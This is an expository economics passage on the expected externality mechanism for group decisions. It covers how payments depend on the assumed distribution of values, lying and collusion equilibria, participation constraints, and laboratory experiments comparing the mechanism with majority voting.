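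| Mean value | Tie density at zero | Cost of reporting 1 | Cost of reporting −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.0054 | 0.0024 | 0.0031 |
| 0.3 | 0.00044 | 0.00018 | 0.00027 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000015 | 0.00000005 | 0.0000001 |

If values are measured in thousands of dollars, a member who reports a value of 1 pays $20 before rebates when the mean value is zero, but about 0.005 cents when the mean is 0.5.

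These tiny payments are correct because, with an expected total of 50, a report of 1 or −1 almost never changes the decision. Even a report as extreme as −25 costs only about 0.14 when the mean is 0.5, compared with about 3.8 when the mean is zero. Weyl observes that in a large enough group, a member can report two-thirds of the expected total against the favoured option and still pay almost nothing.

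With a mean of 0.5, the payments are also "nothing like quadratic", as Weyl puts it. An opponent pays about twice as much as a supporter for a report of the same size, because her report moves towards the likely totals and a supporter's moves away from them. For the same reason, doubling a report from 1 to 2 multiplies the payment by 2.9, while doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies the payment by 5.6. Under a quadratic rule, both would be 4.

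The larger the group, the more precisely the organiser must know the mean. With eleven people, a mean of 0.5 reduces the tie density at zero by a factor of 3.5. With 1,001 people, the same mean reduces it by a factor with 55 digits. Equation (5) holds only if the mean is small compared with σ/√(n − 1), which is 0.1 in the group of 101. If the mean is about that size, the cost is still close to quadratic, but the coefficient depends on the mean as well as on σ.

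That standard is hard to meet. Suppose the organiser surveys 100 similar people, who all answer truthfully, and uses their average value to estimate the mean. The standard error of that estimate is also 0.1. If her estimate is zero but the true mean is 0.1, she charges 0.020 for a report of 1, when the correct payment is 0.011. With the same estimate and a true mean of 0.2, she charges more than eight times the correct amount. A larger group would need a proportionally larger survey to do as well.

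Knowing the exact mean and standard deviation of individual values would still not be enough to set the payments. The central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution of totals, so a tie there has nearly the same density whatever the shape of the distribution of individual values, but the density of a tie five standard deviations from the mean depends heavily on that shape.

To see how much, let E be a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most draws are small and a few are large. Suppose each value is E − 0.5. The mean is 0.5 and σ is 1, as before, but there are a few strong supporters, and no opponent's value is below −0.5. In a group of 101, a tie is then about 120 million times less likely than if the same distribution were shifted to a mean of zero. If each value is instead 1.5 − E, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but there are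 a few strong opponents, and a tie is only about 19,000 times less likely than with a mean of zero. With a mean of zero, the normal distribution and both exponential ones all have a tie density of about 0.040. But with a mean of 0.5, the organiser needs to know how common strong opponents are, which she can hardly learn from a small sample.

The simple limit therefore covers only a special case. Goeree and Zhang consider only choices where neither option is favoured beforehand. Weyl objects that a mean value of exactly zero is mostly of theoretical interest, and he distinguishes three cases: a mean of zero, a mean that shrinks with the square root of the group's size, and a fixed nonzero mean. With a fixed nonzero mean, the expected externality payment for any given report falls exponentially as the group grows. A quadratic price per vote set in advance does not fall, so the two rules differ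 more in larger groups.

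## What can fail even when the distribution is known

Even if the organiser knows the distribution of values exactly and charges the correct payments, the proof shows only that a member acting alone does best by reporting honestly when everyone else is honest. Members may instead agree on their reports beforehand, refuse to take part, or expect one another to lie.

### Equilibria in which people lie

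In the three-person example, where values are −6 or 10, an opponent who expects the other two to report 10 regardless of their values does best by also reporting 10. The same is true of every opponent, so everyone reporting 10 is an equilibrium.

In this equilibrium, the group adopts the project every time. All reports are the same, so no one pays or receives a transfer. The three members' total expected payoff is 6 instead of 9, because they adopt the project even when at least two of them oppose it. An opponent gets −6 instead of an expected −2.5, while a supporter gets 10 instead of an expected 8.5.

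The organiser is right about the members' values here but wrongly expects them to report honestly. She pays a member 2 more for reporting 10 because that report gives the others 2 more on average if they are honest. If the others always report 10, the member's report does nothing for them, but she still pays the extra 2.

Supporters do best to report honestly whatever the others do. Suppose each opponent lies with probability a. A member's report then changes the decision with probability (1 − a²)/2, the chance that exactly one of the other two reports 10. An opponent who lies gains 2 for certain but loses 6 if her report changes the decision, so her expected net gain is 3a² − 1. This is positive only if a is greater than 1/√3, so honesty is her best reply unless she expects other opponents to lie more than about 58% of the time.

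The pivotal tax also has bad equilibria. If everyone reports 10, nobody is decisive and nobody pays, so no one gains by changing her report. But an opponent who switches to an honest report loses nothing under the pivotal tax, while she loses 2 under the expected externality mechanism.

Game theorists often try to rule out implausible behaviour by eliminating weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Eliminating these strategies can make others weakly dominated, so they repeat the process until no weakly dominated strategies remain. Csóka shows that under the expected externality mechanism, this process can remove every efficient outcome and leave an inefficient one.

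In his example, three people choose between no investment, a small investment and a big one. The first two are each equally likely to have a low or a high type, and the third has only one type.

| Option | First member (low / high) | Second member (low / high) | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Small | 10 / 20 | 0 / 0 | −10 |
| Big | 20 / 32 | 5 / 10 | −30 |

If the first member reports low, the group makes no investment. If the first member reports high, the group makes a small investment when the second reports low and a big one when the second reports high. This rule is efficient if both members report honestly. The mechanism charges the first member 15 for reporting high instead of low, and charges the second member 4 for doing the same.

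1. A high first member gains at least 5 by reporting high, whatever the second member does. The first member therefore reports high at least half of the time.
2. Given this, a high second member gains at least 1 by reporting high, so the second member also reports high at least half of the time.
3. A low first member now never loses by reporting high, and gains if low second members sometimes exaggerate. Reporting high therefore weakly dominates honesty.
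4. Since the first member now always reports high, a low second member gains 1 by doing the same.

Both members always end up reporting high, so the group always makes the big investment, even when both types are low and the group loses 5 in total.

The third step depends on a tie. When the first member is low and the second is high, all three options have a total value of zero, so a low first member is indifferent if the second member is honest. Csóka proves that honesty survives every order of elimination if each combination of values has only one efficient decision. The example with values of −6 and 10 meets this condition because the total is always −18, −2, 14 or 30, never zero.

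He does not find this very reassuring, since a tiny change in the values can break a tie while leaving the incentives almost the same. The problem can also occur with only two options. Csóka reports an example by Alexander Piankov with three people, in which elimination removes every efficient outcome whichever option the organiser picks in a tie. Csóka conjectures that in some settings even choosing at random would not help.

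### Agreements between members

An opponent and a supporter in the three-person example can gain at the third member's expense by both reporting 10.

| Third member's value | Pair's joint payoff if honest | Pair's joint payoff if both report 10 | Third member's payoff if the pair is honest | Third member's payoff if the pair colludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 6 | −1 | −8 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 10 |

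The pair gains 3 on average, either 5 or 1 depending on the third member. The opponent in the pair would lose 1 on average from the false report, but the supporter gains 4 and can compensate her privately. The third member loses 4 on average, so the group loses 1. To collude, the two must know or believe each other's values and trust each other to pay. Csóka mentions another example, from joint work, in which both colluders gain without a side payment.

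In a large group with a non-zero mean, two people can do far more damage. Weyl considers a project that most people favour, where two opponents each report about −3/4 of the expected total (n times the mean value). Together they subtract one and a half times that total, which is enough to block the project. Each still pays very little, because a single report of that size would almost never change the decision if everyone else were honest.

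In a group of 1,001 people whose values are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and σ = 1, the two opponents each report about −375. For either opponent, the total of the other 1,000 values has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 31.6. A report of −375 would overrule the others only if their total were between 0 and 375, and 375 is almost four standard deviations below the mean. The chance of this is about one in 25,000, and the others would lose about 370 on average when it happened, so each opponent pays roughly 0.015 before rebates.

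If values are in thousands of dollars, two people can block a project worth about $500,000 to the group by paying $15 each. They are almost certain to succeed, because the other 999 values would have to total more than $750,000, about eight standard deviations above the mean, for the project to go ahead. A single opponent could block it almost as surely by reporting −$600,000, but she would pay about $500,000.

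The agreement needs little enforcement, since neither opponent can save more than 0.015 by backing out. Weyl adds that one person could carry out the same attack by taking part under two identities.

Limiting reports to possible values would stop this particular attack, since nobody in such a group has a value near −375. A normal distribution has no lowest value, so the organiser would have to choose a cut-off. A cut-off of −3 would exclude the honest report of about one person in 4,300. Two opponents could then subtract at most 6 from a total of about 500. The roughly 310 opponents have an average value of −0.64, so about 210 of them would have to exaggerate to −3 to block the project.

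These 210 people would still pay almost nothing, because a tie is nearly 16 standard deviations from the expected total. The limit makes collusion harder to organise but not expensive. It also does not help in the three-person example, where −6 and 10 are already the only permitted reports.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, study groups that coordinate their reports in populations so large that no individual's report affects the decision. In their example, a public good costs 4 per head. Thirty percent of people value it at 10, and the rest value it at either 3 or nothing. Providing it is efficient if more than a third of the population value it at 3. The honest reports of the people who value it at 3 therefore justify providing it, even though each of them pays 4 and so loses 1. Individually they have no reason to lie, but as a group they would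 do better to report zero.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig then ask which rules are safe from such coalitions whatever people believe about one another. For a single indivisible project, they find that if such a rule treats people alike and never drops the project because values rise, it can depend only on how many people are for and against the project, not on how much they care. Their result applies to rules that cannot depend on beliefs, so it leaves open what an organiser who knows the distribution could do.

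### Paying the people affected

With two members, the expected externality mechanism already gives each some protection from the other's report. Each member funds the other's entire payment, which equals what she gains on average from his report. If she is honest, her expected utility, averaged over her own possible values, is therefore the same whatever he reports. In the two-person example with uniform values, this utility is 1/6.

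With three members, dividing the costs equally breaks this link. Each member pays half of what each of the others receives, even if the recipient's report helped only one of the two people paying. Csóka and his co-authors propose a "guaranteed utility mechanism" that restores the link by settling each effect between the two people concerned.

Members still report without seeing one another's reports, but the organiser processes the reports one at a time. At each step, she calculates how the new report changes every other member's expected benefit from the decision. If a member's expected benefit rises, that member pays the increase to the person who made the report. If it falls, the person who made the report pays that member the difference.

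In the three-person example, each member starts with an expectation of 3. Suppose the reports, in order, are −6, −6 and 10.

1. The first report of −6 lowers the expectations of the second and third members from 3 to 2.5. The first member pays each of them 0.5.
2. The second report of −6 settles that the group will reject the project. This raises the first member's expectation from −1.5 to zero, so she pays the second member 1.5. It lowers the third member's from 2.5 to zero, so the second member pays the third 2.5.
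3. The third report of 10 changes nothing, so nobody pays for it.

The net transfers are −2.5, −0.5 and 3, which sum to zero. The organiser can treat members alike by averaging the payments over all possible orders. An honest member's utility, averaged over her two equally likely values, then compares with her utility under the original mechanism as follows.

| The other two report | Expected externality mechanism | Guaranteed utility mechanism |
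|---|---|---|
| −6 and −6 | 1 | 3 |
| −6 and 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 3 |

The constant 3 rules out inefficient equilibria. Each member could get 3 by being honest, so she must expect at least that much in any equilibrium. The three members together must therefore expect at least 9, which is the most the project can provide.

Collusion fails for a similar reason. If two members collude against an honest third, she still expects 3, so the pair can expect at most 6, the same as if they were honest. When an opponent and a supporter both report 10, their joint payoff now falls from 3 to 2 if the third member is an opponent, and from 5 to 4 if the third is a supporter.

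The change also affects the payments. An opponent outvoted by two supporters now receives 2 instead of paying 2. But when two opponents block the project, each now pays the lone supporter 3 instead of 1.

The organiser still needs the distribution, because every payment is a change in an expected value. The guarantee also requires values to be independent, and it fails if the others can adjust their reports to a member's actual value. The figure of 3 is an average over both values a member might have, and an opponent who already knows her value still expects −2.5.

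### When members may refuse

An opponent expects −2.5 from the expected externality mechanism, and a supporter expects 8.5. Whether an opponent wants to take part depends on what would happen if she refused. If her refusal would keep the status quo, which gives her zero, she has a reason to refuse. The next table shows what each kind of member would get from several alternatives to the mechanism.

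| If a member refuses | Opponent gets | Supporter gets | Who prefers to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group drops the project | 0 | 0 | opponents |
| The group takes a majority vote without payments | −1.5 | 7.5 | opponents |
| A coin flip decides | −3 | 5 | nobody |
| The other two decide without her | −4.5 | 7.5 | nobody |
| The project goes ahead | −6 | 10 | supporters |

In this example, different payments could persuade opponents to give up the status quo. Whenever two supporters outvote an opponent, each supporter could pay the opponent 3, so that opponents are never worse off than under the status quo. Honesty would remain an equilibrium, because a supporter would expect 6 from reporting honestly and only 4 from posing as an opponent to collect the compensation.

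This works because only two values are possible, which leaves a wide range of payments that tempt neither opponents nor supporters to lie. When values vary continuously, the need for honest reports fixes the average transfer for each report up to a constant. In the two-person example with values uniform between −1 and 1, a member with value v expects 1/12 + v/2 + v²/4 from the mechanism. This is negative for any value below about −0.18, and at v = −1 it is −1/6. An honest report of −1 always blocks the project, so a member with that value would pay on average for a result that a veto would give her for free.

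The organiser could add a constant to one member's transfers, but she would have to subtract it from the other's to balance the budget. To satisfy both members whatever their values, she would need 1/3 from outside, which is the entire expected gain from the efficient decision.

In *Flip a coin or vote?*, Hoffmann and Renes (2021) connect this problem to earlier impossibility results. Güth and Hellwig showed in the 1980s that, without a subsidy, voluntary participation prevents the efficient private supply of a public good. Mailath and Postlewaite extended this result to groups of any size in 1990. In these settings, no rule can combine honest reports, the efficient decision and a balanced budget if each person can insist on the status quo after learning her value.

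Large groups make the conflict worse. If every opponent must consent, the group has to compensate the most strongly opposed. But one person's report hardly affects the decision in a large group, so a supporter can claim to be strongly opposed and collect the compensation with little risk to the project. The group would therefore have to pay everyone nearly as much as its strongest opponents, leaving nobody to provide the money. Goeree and Zhang note that, for this reason, the chance of accepting a proposal may fall toward zero as a group grows, even if everyone knows the proposal would raise total welfare.

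Goeree and Zhang nevertheless describe both the expected externality mechanism and their own quadratic version of it as "individually rational", meaning that nobody would rather stay out. The two claims are compatible because they assume different alternatives to taking part. Goeree and Zhang consider a choice between two proposals, one of which will replace the current policy, so nobody can keep the status quo by refusing. Their proof compares taking part with a payoff of zero, which is what a member would get on average from a coin flip, since her payoffs from the two proposals are equal and opposite. She can get at least that by bidding zero, which gives her an even chance of either result and a share of the others' payments.

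In the two-person example, a coin flip is worth v/2 to a member who gets v or zero from the decision. The mechanism gives her 1/12 + v²/4 more than that. Because this difference is positive for every value, everyone prefers the mechanism to a coin flip, although many opponents would prefer the status quo. According to Hoffmann and Renes, later work by Schmitz and by Segal and Whinston showed more generally that an uncertain alternative can make people willing to accept an efficient rule.

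Many groups can impose a decision without anyone's consent. Goeree and Zhang point out that a homeowner cannot escape a zoning change by ignoring the referendum, and Bierbrauer and Hellwig set participation aside because a state can force people to contribute. Grüner (2023), in *Freedom*, notes that a benevolent planner could use the expected externality mechanism to achieve efficiency without giving anyone a right to refuse. He argues that the right can still be justified because real rules come from self-interested rulers or political competitors, who may propose something inefficient or very unequal. In some of these cases, the right to refuse prevents more harm than it causes.

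Whether the three-person group agrees to use the mechanism also depends on when it decides. Before the members know their values, each expects 3 from the mechanism and nothing from the status quo, so all would agree. Once they know who gains from the project, any opponent of the project has a reason to object to the mechanism.

### An experiment on choosing the rule

Hoffmann and Renes tested this with 150 participants at the University of Mannheim, who made decisions in new groups of three in each of 18 rounds. In every round, participants chose between two of four rules: the expected externality mechanism, a majority vote, the status quo and a coin flip. The computer then picked one member of the group at random and applied the rule she had chosen. Participants chose before learning their values in the first 12 rounds and after learning them in the last six. The computer also selected one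 round for payment, on top of a €9 fee for attending.

Each treatment used four equally likely values, in euros. In the symmetric treatment, they were −3, −1, 1 and 3. The right-skewed treatment replaced 3 with 7, and the left-skewed treatment replaced −3 with −7. A smaller fourth treatment, with 18 participants, used −3, −2, −1 and 7. Members using the expected externality mechanism could report only these values, and the experimenters told them that honesty would maximise their expected earnings if the others were honest.

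The working paper *Flip a coin or vote* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2016) gives the exact shares of participants who chose each rule. The table shows how many gave up the status quo in the symmetric treatment.

| Rule chosen over the status quo | Before learning values | After learning of a positive value | After learning of a negative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected externality mechanism | 77% | 90% | 0% |
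| Majority vote | 88% | 95% | 0% |
| Coin flip | 46% | 95% | 0% |

Every participant with a negative value chose the status quo, whatever the alternative rule was. In this experiment, one randomly selected member's choice could change the rule, but if groups had needed unanimous consent, a single member with a negative value would have kept the status quo. In the first three treatments, seven groups in eight contain at least one such member.

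When the alternative was a coin flip, most participants still chose the expected externality mechanism after learning their values: 87% in the symmetric treatment, 76% in the right-skewed one and 73% in the left-skewed one. The theory predicts that everyone would choose it. Participants with a value of 3 in the left-skewed treatment were evenly split, though there were few observations for each value.

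Participants were less keen on the mechanism when the alternative was a majority vote. Before learning their values, 36% preferred the mechanism to voting in the symmetric treatment, 42% in the right-skewed one and 70% in the left-skewed one. The participants' results help to explain this. Hoffmann and Renes used the reports and votes from the first 12 rounds to calculate how much each rule would earn a group on average.

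| Treatment | Mechanism, in theory | Mechanism, as played | Majority vote, in theory | Majority vote, as played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | €1.59 | €1.18 | €1.50 | €1.34 |
| Right-skewed | €4.36 | €3.84 | €3.75 | €3.68 |
| Left-skewed | €1.36 | €0.93 | €0.75 | €0.66 |
| −3, −2, −1 and 7 | €3.28 | €2.93 | €2.02 | €2.24 |

In the symmetric treatment, majority voting is nearly efficient in theory, so measuring how much people cared could add little surplus. Mistakes in reporting outweighed that small gain. The mechanism did better in the other treatments, where one possible value was much larger than the rest, but it still lost between 11% and 32% of its theoretical surplus. Across all treatments, groups made the efficient decision 85% of the time with the mechanism and 77% of the time with majority voting, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

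About 30% of reports in the three main treatments were false. Many only overstated or understated a value, which did fairly little damage in the symmetric treatment. Reports with the wrong sign were more harmful and came almost entirely from opponents. In the first 12 rounds of the symmetric treatment, participants with negative values reported positive ones 14 times out of 90, while those with positive values reported negative ones once out of 93.

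This looks like the false support in the bad equilibrium of the three-person example, but Hoffmann and Renes calculated that here an honest report was always among the best replies to how the others actually behaved. Confusing −3 with 3 cannot fully explain the wrong signs, because they persisted in the fourth treatment, where no two values had the same size. Hoffmann and Renes had no explanation for the pattern. Participants made far fewer mistakes when voting, with between 89% and 100% of votes matching the voter's value, depending on the treatment and the value.

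## What happens when the organiser assumes the wrong distribution

Suppose the members know the true distribution of values, but the organiser computes the payments from a different one. The budget still balances, as it does with any payment function, but members no longer have a reason to be honest. For Tideman and Plassmann, the mechanism's "major short-coming" is that the organiser and the members must hold the same beliefs about the tie density.

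### How members respond to the wrong payments

Let g₀ be the density that the organiser assumes for the total of the others' reports, and g the true density of that total. By equation (2), her payment changes at the rate −r g₀(−r) as a member raises her report. The member's own expected benefit rises at the rate v g(−r). At her best report the two cancel:

(6) r g₀(−r) = v g(−r).

Her report divided by her value therefore equals the true tie density divided by the assumed one. If ties are twice as likely as the organiser thinks, each extra dollar she reports costs her half what it should, and she reports twice her value.

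The density g describes the others' reports, which may also be false. If they exaggerate, their reports spread out, ties become rarer, and each member has less reason to exaggerate. In equilibrium, equation (6) must hold for every member at once.

Gorelkina (2017), in *The expected externality mechanism in a level-k environment*, studies the same mismatch when it comes from the members' expectations rather than the organiser's error. The organiser knows the distribution of values, but some members expect the others to report at random instead of honestly. Honesty is still the best reply for these members if the random reports they expect follow the organiser's distribution, but generally not otherwise.

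### A mistake about scale

In the earlier two-person example, values were uniform between −1 and 1, the tie density was 1/2, and a report of r cost r²/4. Suppose the organiser uses these payments, but both members' values are actually uniform between −1/2 and 1/2.

If the other member is honest, the true tie density is 1, so a member's best report is 2v, up to a limit of 1/2, at which she is certain to get her way. But the other member has the same reason to exaggerate. If both multiply their values by k, their reports cover a range k times as wide, and the tie density falls to 1/k. Equation (6) becomes r/2 = v/k, so the best report is (2/k)v. This matches the assumed report, kv, when k² = 2, so both members exaggerate by a factor of √2 (about 1.41).

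To check this, consider a member who values adoption at 0.4 and whose partner exaggerates by a factor of √2. Excluding amounts that her report can't change, her expected payoff is 0.280 if she reports 0.57 (0.4 × √2), 0.273 if she reports honestly, and 0.275 if she reports 0.71 to make adoption certain.

The decision is still efficient, because √2(v₁ + v₂) has the same sign as v₁ + v₂. The transfers are also the same as if the organiser had known the distribution, because a member with value v pays (√2v)²/4 = v²/2, the amount equation (4) gives for a tie density of 1.

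The participants know the distribution themselves and adjust their reports to it. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a similar effect in auctions where all bidders have the same known budget. For a class of distributions, an auction in which every bidder pays her bid, whether or not she wins, achieves the highest possible welfare even though the seller does not know the distribution. No rule designed to elicit honest reports can match this across the whole class.

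Goeree and Zhang prove that with two people, a quadratic price leads to an efficient decision whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as it is symmetric and the same for both. The two may not bid honestly, but the decision is still efficient because the one who cares more always bids more.

In a large group with a mean of zero, assuming the wrong standard deviation does equally little harm. If the organiser assumes σ₀ instead of σ, everyone multiplies her value by about the same factor, √(σ₀/σ). For example, if the organiser assumes twice the true σ, everyone exaggerates by a factor of about √2. Weyl likewise notes that when the mean is zero, the coefficient of a quadratic payment doesn't affect the outcome.

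Goeree and Zhang tested a wrong price in their laboratory elections by charging some groups of eleven double. In theory, this divides every bid by about √2. An extremist's bid falls from 7 to 5, while a moderate's would fall from 1 to 0.7 but stays at 1 because bids had to be whole numbers. The predicted efficiency was still 99.7%. In the second half of the experiment, the groups that had chosen bidding achieved 89.1% of the possible surplus at the doubled price and 84.8% at the normal one, with no significant difference between the two.

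The subjects made another kind of mistake at both prices. At the normal price, moderates bid 2.3 on average instead of 1, while extremists bid 5.8 instead of 7. Goeree and Zhang can explain much of this by assuming that people choose somewhat erratically and overestimate their chance of being decisive. These errors do not cancel out, but here they were too small to do much damage. If everyone had bid exactly these averages, efficiency would have been at least 96%.

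### A mistake about who cares more

Suppose the organiser again charges r²/4, this time for reports of any size. A's values are uniform between −1 and 1, as the organiser assumes, but B's are uniform between −3 and 3.

If both were honest, A would face a tie density of 1/6 instead of 1/2, so her payments would be three times too high. B would face the assumed density of 1/2 for reports up to 1. Raising his report above 1 would have no further effect on the decision, but the organiser would go on charging him. A and B therefore have different reasons to report dishonestly.

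To find the equilibrium, let a and b be the strengths of feeling at which A and B make reports of the same size r, in opposite directions. B's values have a density of 1/6, so his reports have a density of b′/6, where b′ is the rate at which b rises with r. A's reports have a density of a′/2. Equation (6) then gives one condition for each member:

- for A, a b′/6 = r/2, or a b′ = 3r
- for B, b a′/2 = r/2, or b a′ = r.

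Dividing the first condition by the second gives b′/b = 3a′/a. In percentage terms, b grows three times as fast as a, so b is proportional to a³. Neither member has any reason to report more than the other's highest report, so the strongest A and the strongest B must make the same report. Since their strengths are 1 and 3,

(7) b = 3a³.

Adding the two conditions gives (ab)′ = 4r, so ab = 2r². Combined with equation (7), this means A reports √1.5 · a² and B reports √1.5 · (b/3)^(2/3), each with the same sign as the member's value.

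| Strength of feeling | A's report | B's report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| 2 | not possible | 0.93 |
| 3 | not possible | 1.22 |

If A's value is 0.9 and B's is −2, A reports 0.99 and B reports −0.93, so they adopt the project although it makes them 1.1 worse off in total. When both care little, the error is to reject a worthwhile project. If A's value is 0.5 and B's is −0.4, B reports −0.32 and blocks a project worth 0.1 in total.

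The efficient decision gives the two members a combined value of 0.778 on average, and this equilibrium gives them 0.743, which is 4.5% less. They would do better by letting B decide alone, which gives them 0.75 without any reports or payments. To restore honest reporting, the organiser would have to use a separate payment function for each member, which requires knowing whose values vary more.

### A mistake about the mean

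In large groups, a wrong mean can do much more damage. Take the group of 101 people with σ = 1, and suppose that the organiser assumes a mean of 0.5 when the true mean is zero. She thinks that the others' total is centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 10, when it is really centred on zero. Dividing one normal density by the other turns equation (6) into

(8) r = v · exp(12.5 + r/2),

provided the others are honest.

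An opponent with a value of −1 does best by reporting about −19.1. This raises her chance of blocking the project from 54% to 97% and costs her only 0.016. Opponents' reports also depend little on how much they care. An opponent with a value of −0.1 reports about −15, and one with a value of −2 reports about −20.

Equation (8) has no solution for supporters unless their value is below about 0.000003. However much a supporter above that threshold reports, reporting another dollar benefits her more than it adds to her payment. The organiser charges almost nothing for supporting the project because she thinks it will almost certainly pass anyway. Even an infinitely large report would cost less than 0.000001.

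Opponents cannot exaggerate as much as supporters, because their payments rise steeply. A report of −32 costs about 1, so an opponent with a value of −1 would never report anything lower. A single supporter can report 5,000 almost for free and outweigh a hundred opponents. If one does, the group adopts the project whatever its total value and loses the entire expected gain from the efficient decision, which is about 4 compared with rejecting the project outright.

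A cap on reports would stop this, but it would also remove most of the information about how much people care. With a cap of 3 in either direction, nearly everyone does best by reporting 3 or −3 if the other members report honestly. If everyone does so, the group is in effect taking a majority vote.

If the organiser assumes that values have a mean of zero when the true mean is 0.5, people report values that are too small, because she charges them for ties that hardly ever happen. If everyone else reported honestly, a supporter with a value of 1 would report about 0.000004. The opposite mistake makes reports too large.

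Even a small mistake affects the two sides differently. If the organiser assumes a mean of 0.1 instead of zero, and everyone else reports honestly, a supporter whose value is 1 reports about 2.0, while an opponent whose value is −1 reports about −1.4. The most a supporter can pay for any report is now 0.83, and supporters with values above about 2 do best to pay it and exaggerate without limit. A group of 101 has about two such people.

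The damage is so large because there are only two options. Gorelkina studies a different case, where the group chooses a level, such as the size of a park, and each member's loss grows with the square of the distance from her ideal. In her formula for a best reply, a wrong mean adds the same amount to every report, whatever the member's value. It follows that if the organiser's mean is too high by d, a large group in equilibrium overstates by about d/2 per person and builds a park that is too large by the same amount. With two options, the mistake has its effect through the probability of a tie, which falls exponentially as the mean moves away from zero.

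### A mistake about the share of supporters

When only a few values are possible, members may stay honest even if the payments are somewhat wrong. In Csóka's three-person example, the organiser sets the payments by assuming that half of all people are supporters, with value 10, and half are opponents, with value −6. A member receives 2 more for reporting 10 than for reporting −6. The true share of supporters is p.

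If the other two are honest, a member's report changes the decision when exactly one of them is a supporter, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). An opponent who reports 10 therefore gains 2 and loses 12p(1 − p) on average. She stays honest as long as p(1 − p) is at least 1/6, which is true if p is between about 21% and 79%. Supporters are honest whatever p is, because a false report would lose them the 2 and reduce the chance of adoption.

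| True share of supporters | Chance that a report changes the decision | Opponent's average loss from reporting 10 | Her gain in payments | Correct difference in payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1.08 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 42% | 2.52 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 18% | 1.08 | 2 | 0.72 |

At 90%, opponents lie and report 10. Their lies make reports of 10 more common and ties even rarer, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to report 10. The group therefore always adopts the project. That decision is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the group then usually loses a total of 2, so its average total value is 25.20 instead of 25.27.

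When each member has a 10% chance of being a supporter, opponents also lie if they expect the others to be honest. But when supporters are rare, a few lies make ties more likely, which limits the lying. Suppose each opponent lies with probability q. Another member then reports 10 with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. An opponent is indifferent between lying and honesty when this probability is about 21%, so q is about 0.124, or one time in eight.

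With that much lying, the group would do better to drop the project without asking anyone. The efficient decision would be worth 0.41 to the group on average, but in this equilibrium the group gets −0.26. It could do even worse, because everyone reporting 10 is also an equilibrium, as it is under correct payments. The group would then always adopt the project and lose 13.2 on average.

The payments cause the problem here, since a plain majority vote is always efficient in this example and requires no assumption about the distribution of values. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) similarly describes the main message of research on mistaken beliefs as being that a rule has to be simple to withstand them.

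### What the organiser has to get right

If each member i reports her value vᵢ multiplied by some factor kᵢ, the group decides by the sign of k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ. When all the factors are equal and positive, this is the sign of the true total. The organiser can therefore misjudge how common ties are without changing the decision, as long as she is wrong by the same proportion for everyone. Mistakes matter when they make reporting cheaper for one side than for the other, as a wrong mean does, or for some members than for others, as treating A and B alike does.

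The share of opponents who lie is a poor guide to the harm. When 90% of the group are supporters, every opponent lies and the group loses about 0.3% of its surplus. When 10% are supporters, only one opponent in eight lies, but the group loses more than the whole surplus.

An organiser with a sample of values could test her payments before using them. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) proposes using such samples to estimate the most that anyone could gain on average by lying if the others were honest. In the example with values between −1/2 and 1/2, the largest average gain is 1/48, for a member whose value is 1/3. Even with so small a gain, this member's best reply to an honest partner is to report 1/2, which is 50% too high. The test also doesn't measure whether such exaggerations cancel out across members.

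### Where the distribution could come from

The obvious way to estimate the distribution is to poll the group's members, who know most about its values, but they will also have to make the payments. A supporter wants the organiser to believe that the project is popular, because this lowers the payment for supporting it, and an opponent wants the organiser to believe that it is unpopular.

Suppose that the group of 101 has a true mean of zero, and that every supporter in a representative poll overstates her value by 1. The estimated mean rises to 0.5 and the estimated standard deviation to about 1.4. If payments were based on these estimates, a supporter would pay less than 0.001 however large a value she reported. If every opponent also exaggerated by 1, the estimated mean would be correct and only the standard deviation would be too high, which does little harm. But the organiser cannot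 count on both sides exaggerating equally.

She could instead poll similar people outside the group, who have nothing to gain from changing the payments but also have little reason to think hard about their answers. Even if they all answer accurately, a poll of 100 has a standard error of 0.1, and an error of that size is enough to make the strongest supporters exaggerate without limit.

Past votes are easier to collect, but they reveal only the share of people in favour, not how much people cared. *Garbled Elections* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2006) describes a distribution partly by that share and partly by its "bias", meaning how much opponents care on average compared with supporters.

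To calculate the mean value, the organiser needs to know both how many people are on each side and the average value on each side. Suppose that past votes on similar projects split evenly, and that supporters' values average 1. If opponents' values average −1, the mean is zero, but if they average −2, the mean is −0.5. The votes are the same in both cases, but if people on the same side have roughly equal values, the correct payment for a small report in a group of 101 is several hundred times smaller in the second case. The difference is smaller if values vary more within each side.

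The organiser could use reports from earlier uses of the mechanism to judge how much people care, but members who expect this have a reason to distort their reports, as they would in a poll. Earlier reports may also be a poor guide to the next decision, since a group that disagrees about a road may be nearly unanimous about a school. Eguia and colleagues point out that a group using the mechanism for a series of decisions would need a well-informed and benevolent planner to readjust it before each one.

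The organiser could also ask the members what they believe about the distribution. Gorelkina warns that a member will misstate her beliefs if they determine her payment. In the two-person example with values between −1 and 1, a member could claim to be sure that the other member's value is 1. The organiser would then calculate that adoption gives the other member 1, and would make him pay her 1 for any report above −1. With the correct distribution, she would have received 0.09 for honestly reporting 0.8.

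Gorelkina solves this by making members bet on their stated beliefs. In a group of at least three, each member announces a distribution for the next member's report. After the reports, each member receives a reward proportional to the logarithm of the density that her announced distribution gave to the actual report. On average, this reward is highest if she states her true belief. Another member who cannot influence the bet pays the reward, so the budget still balances.

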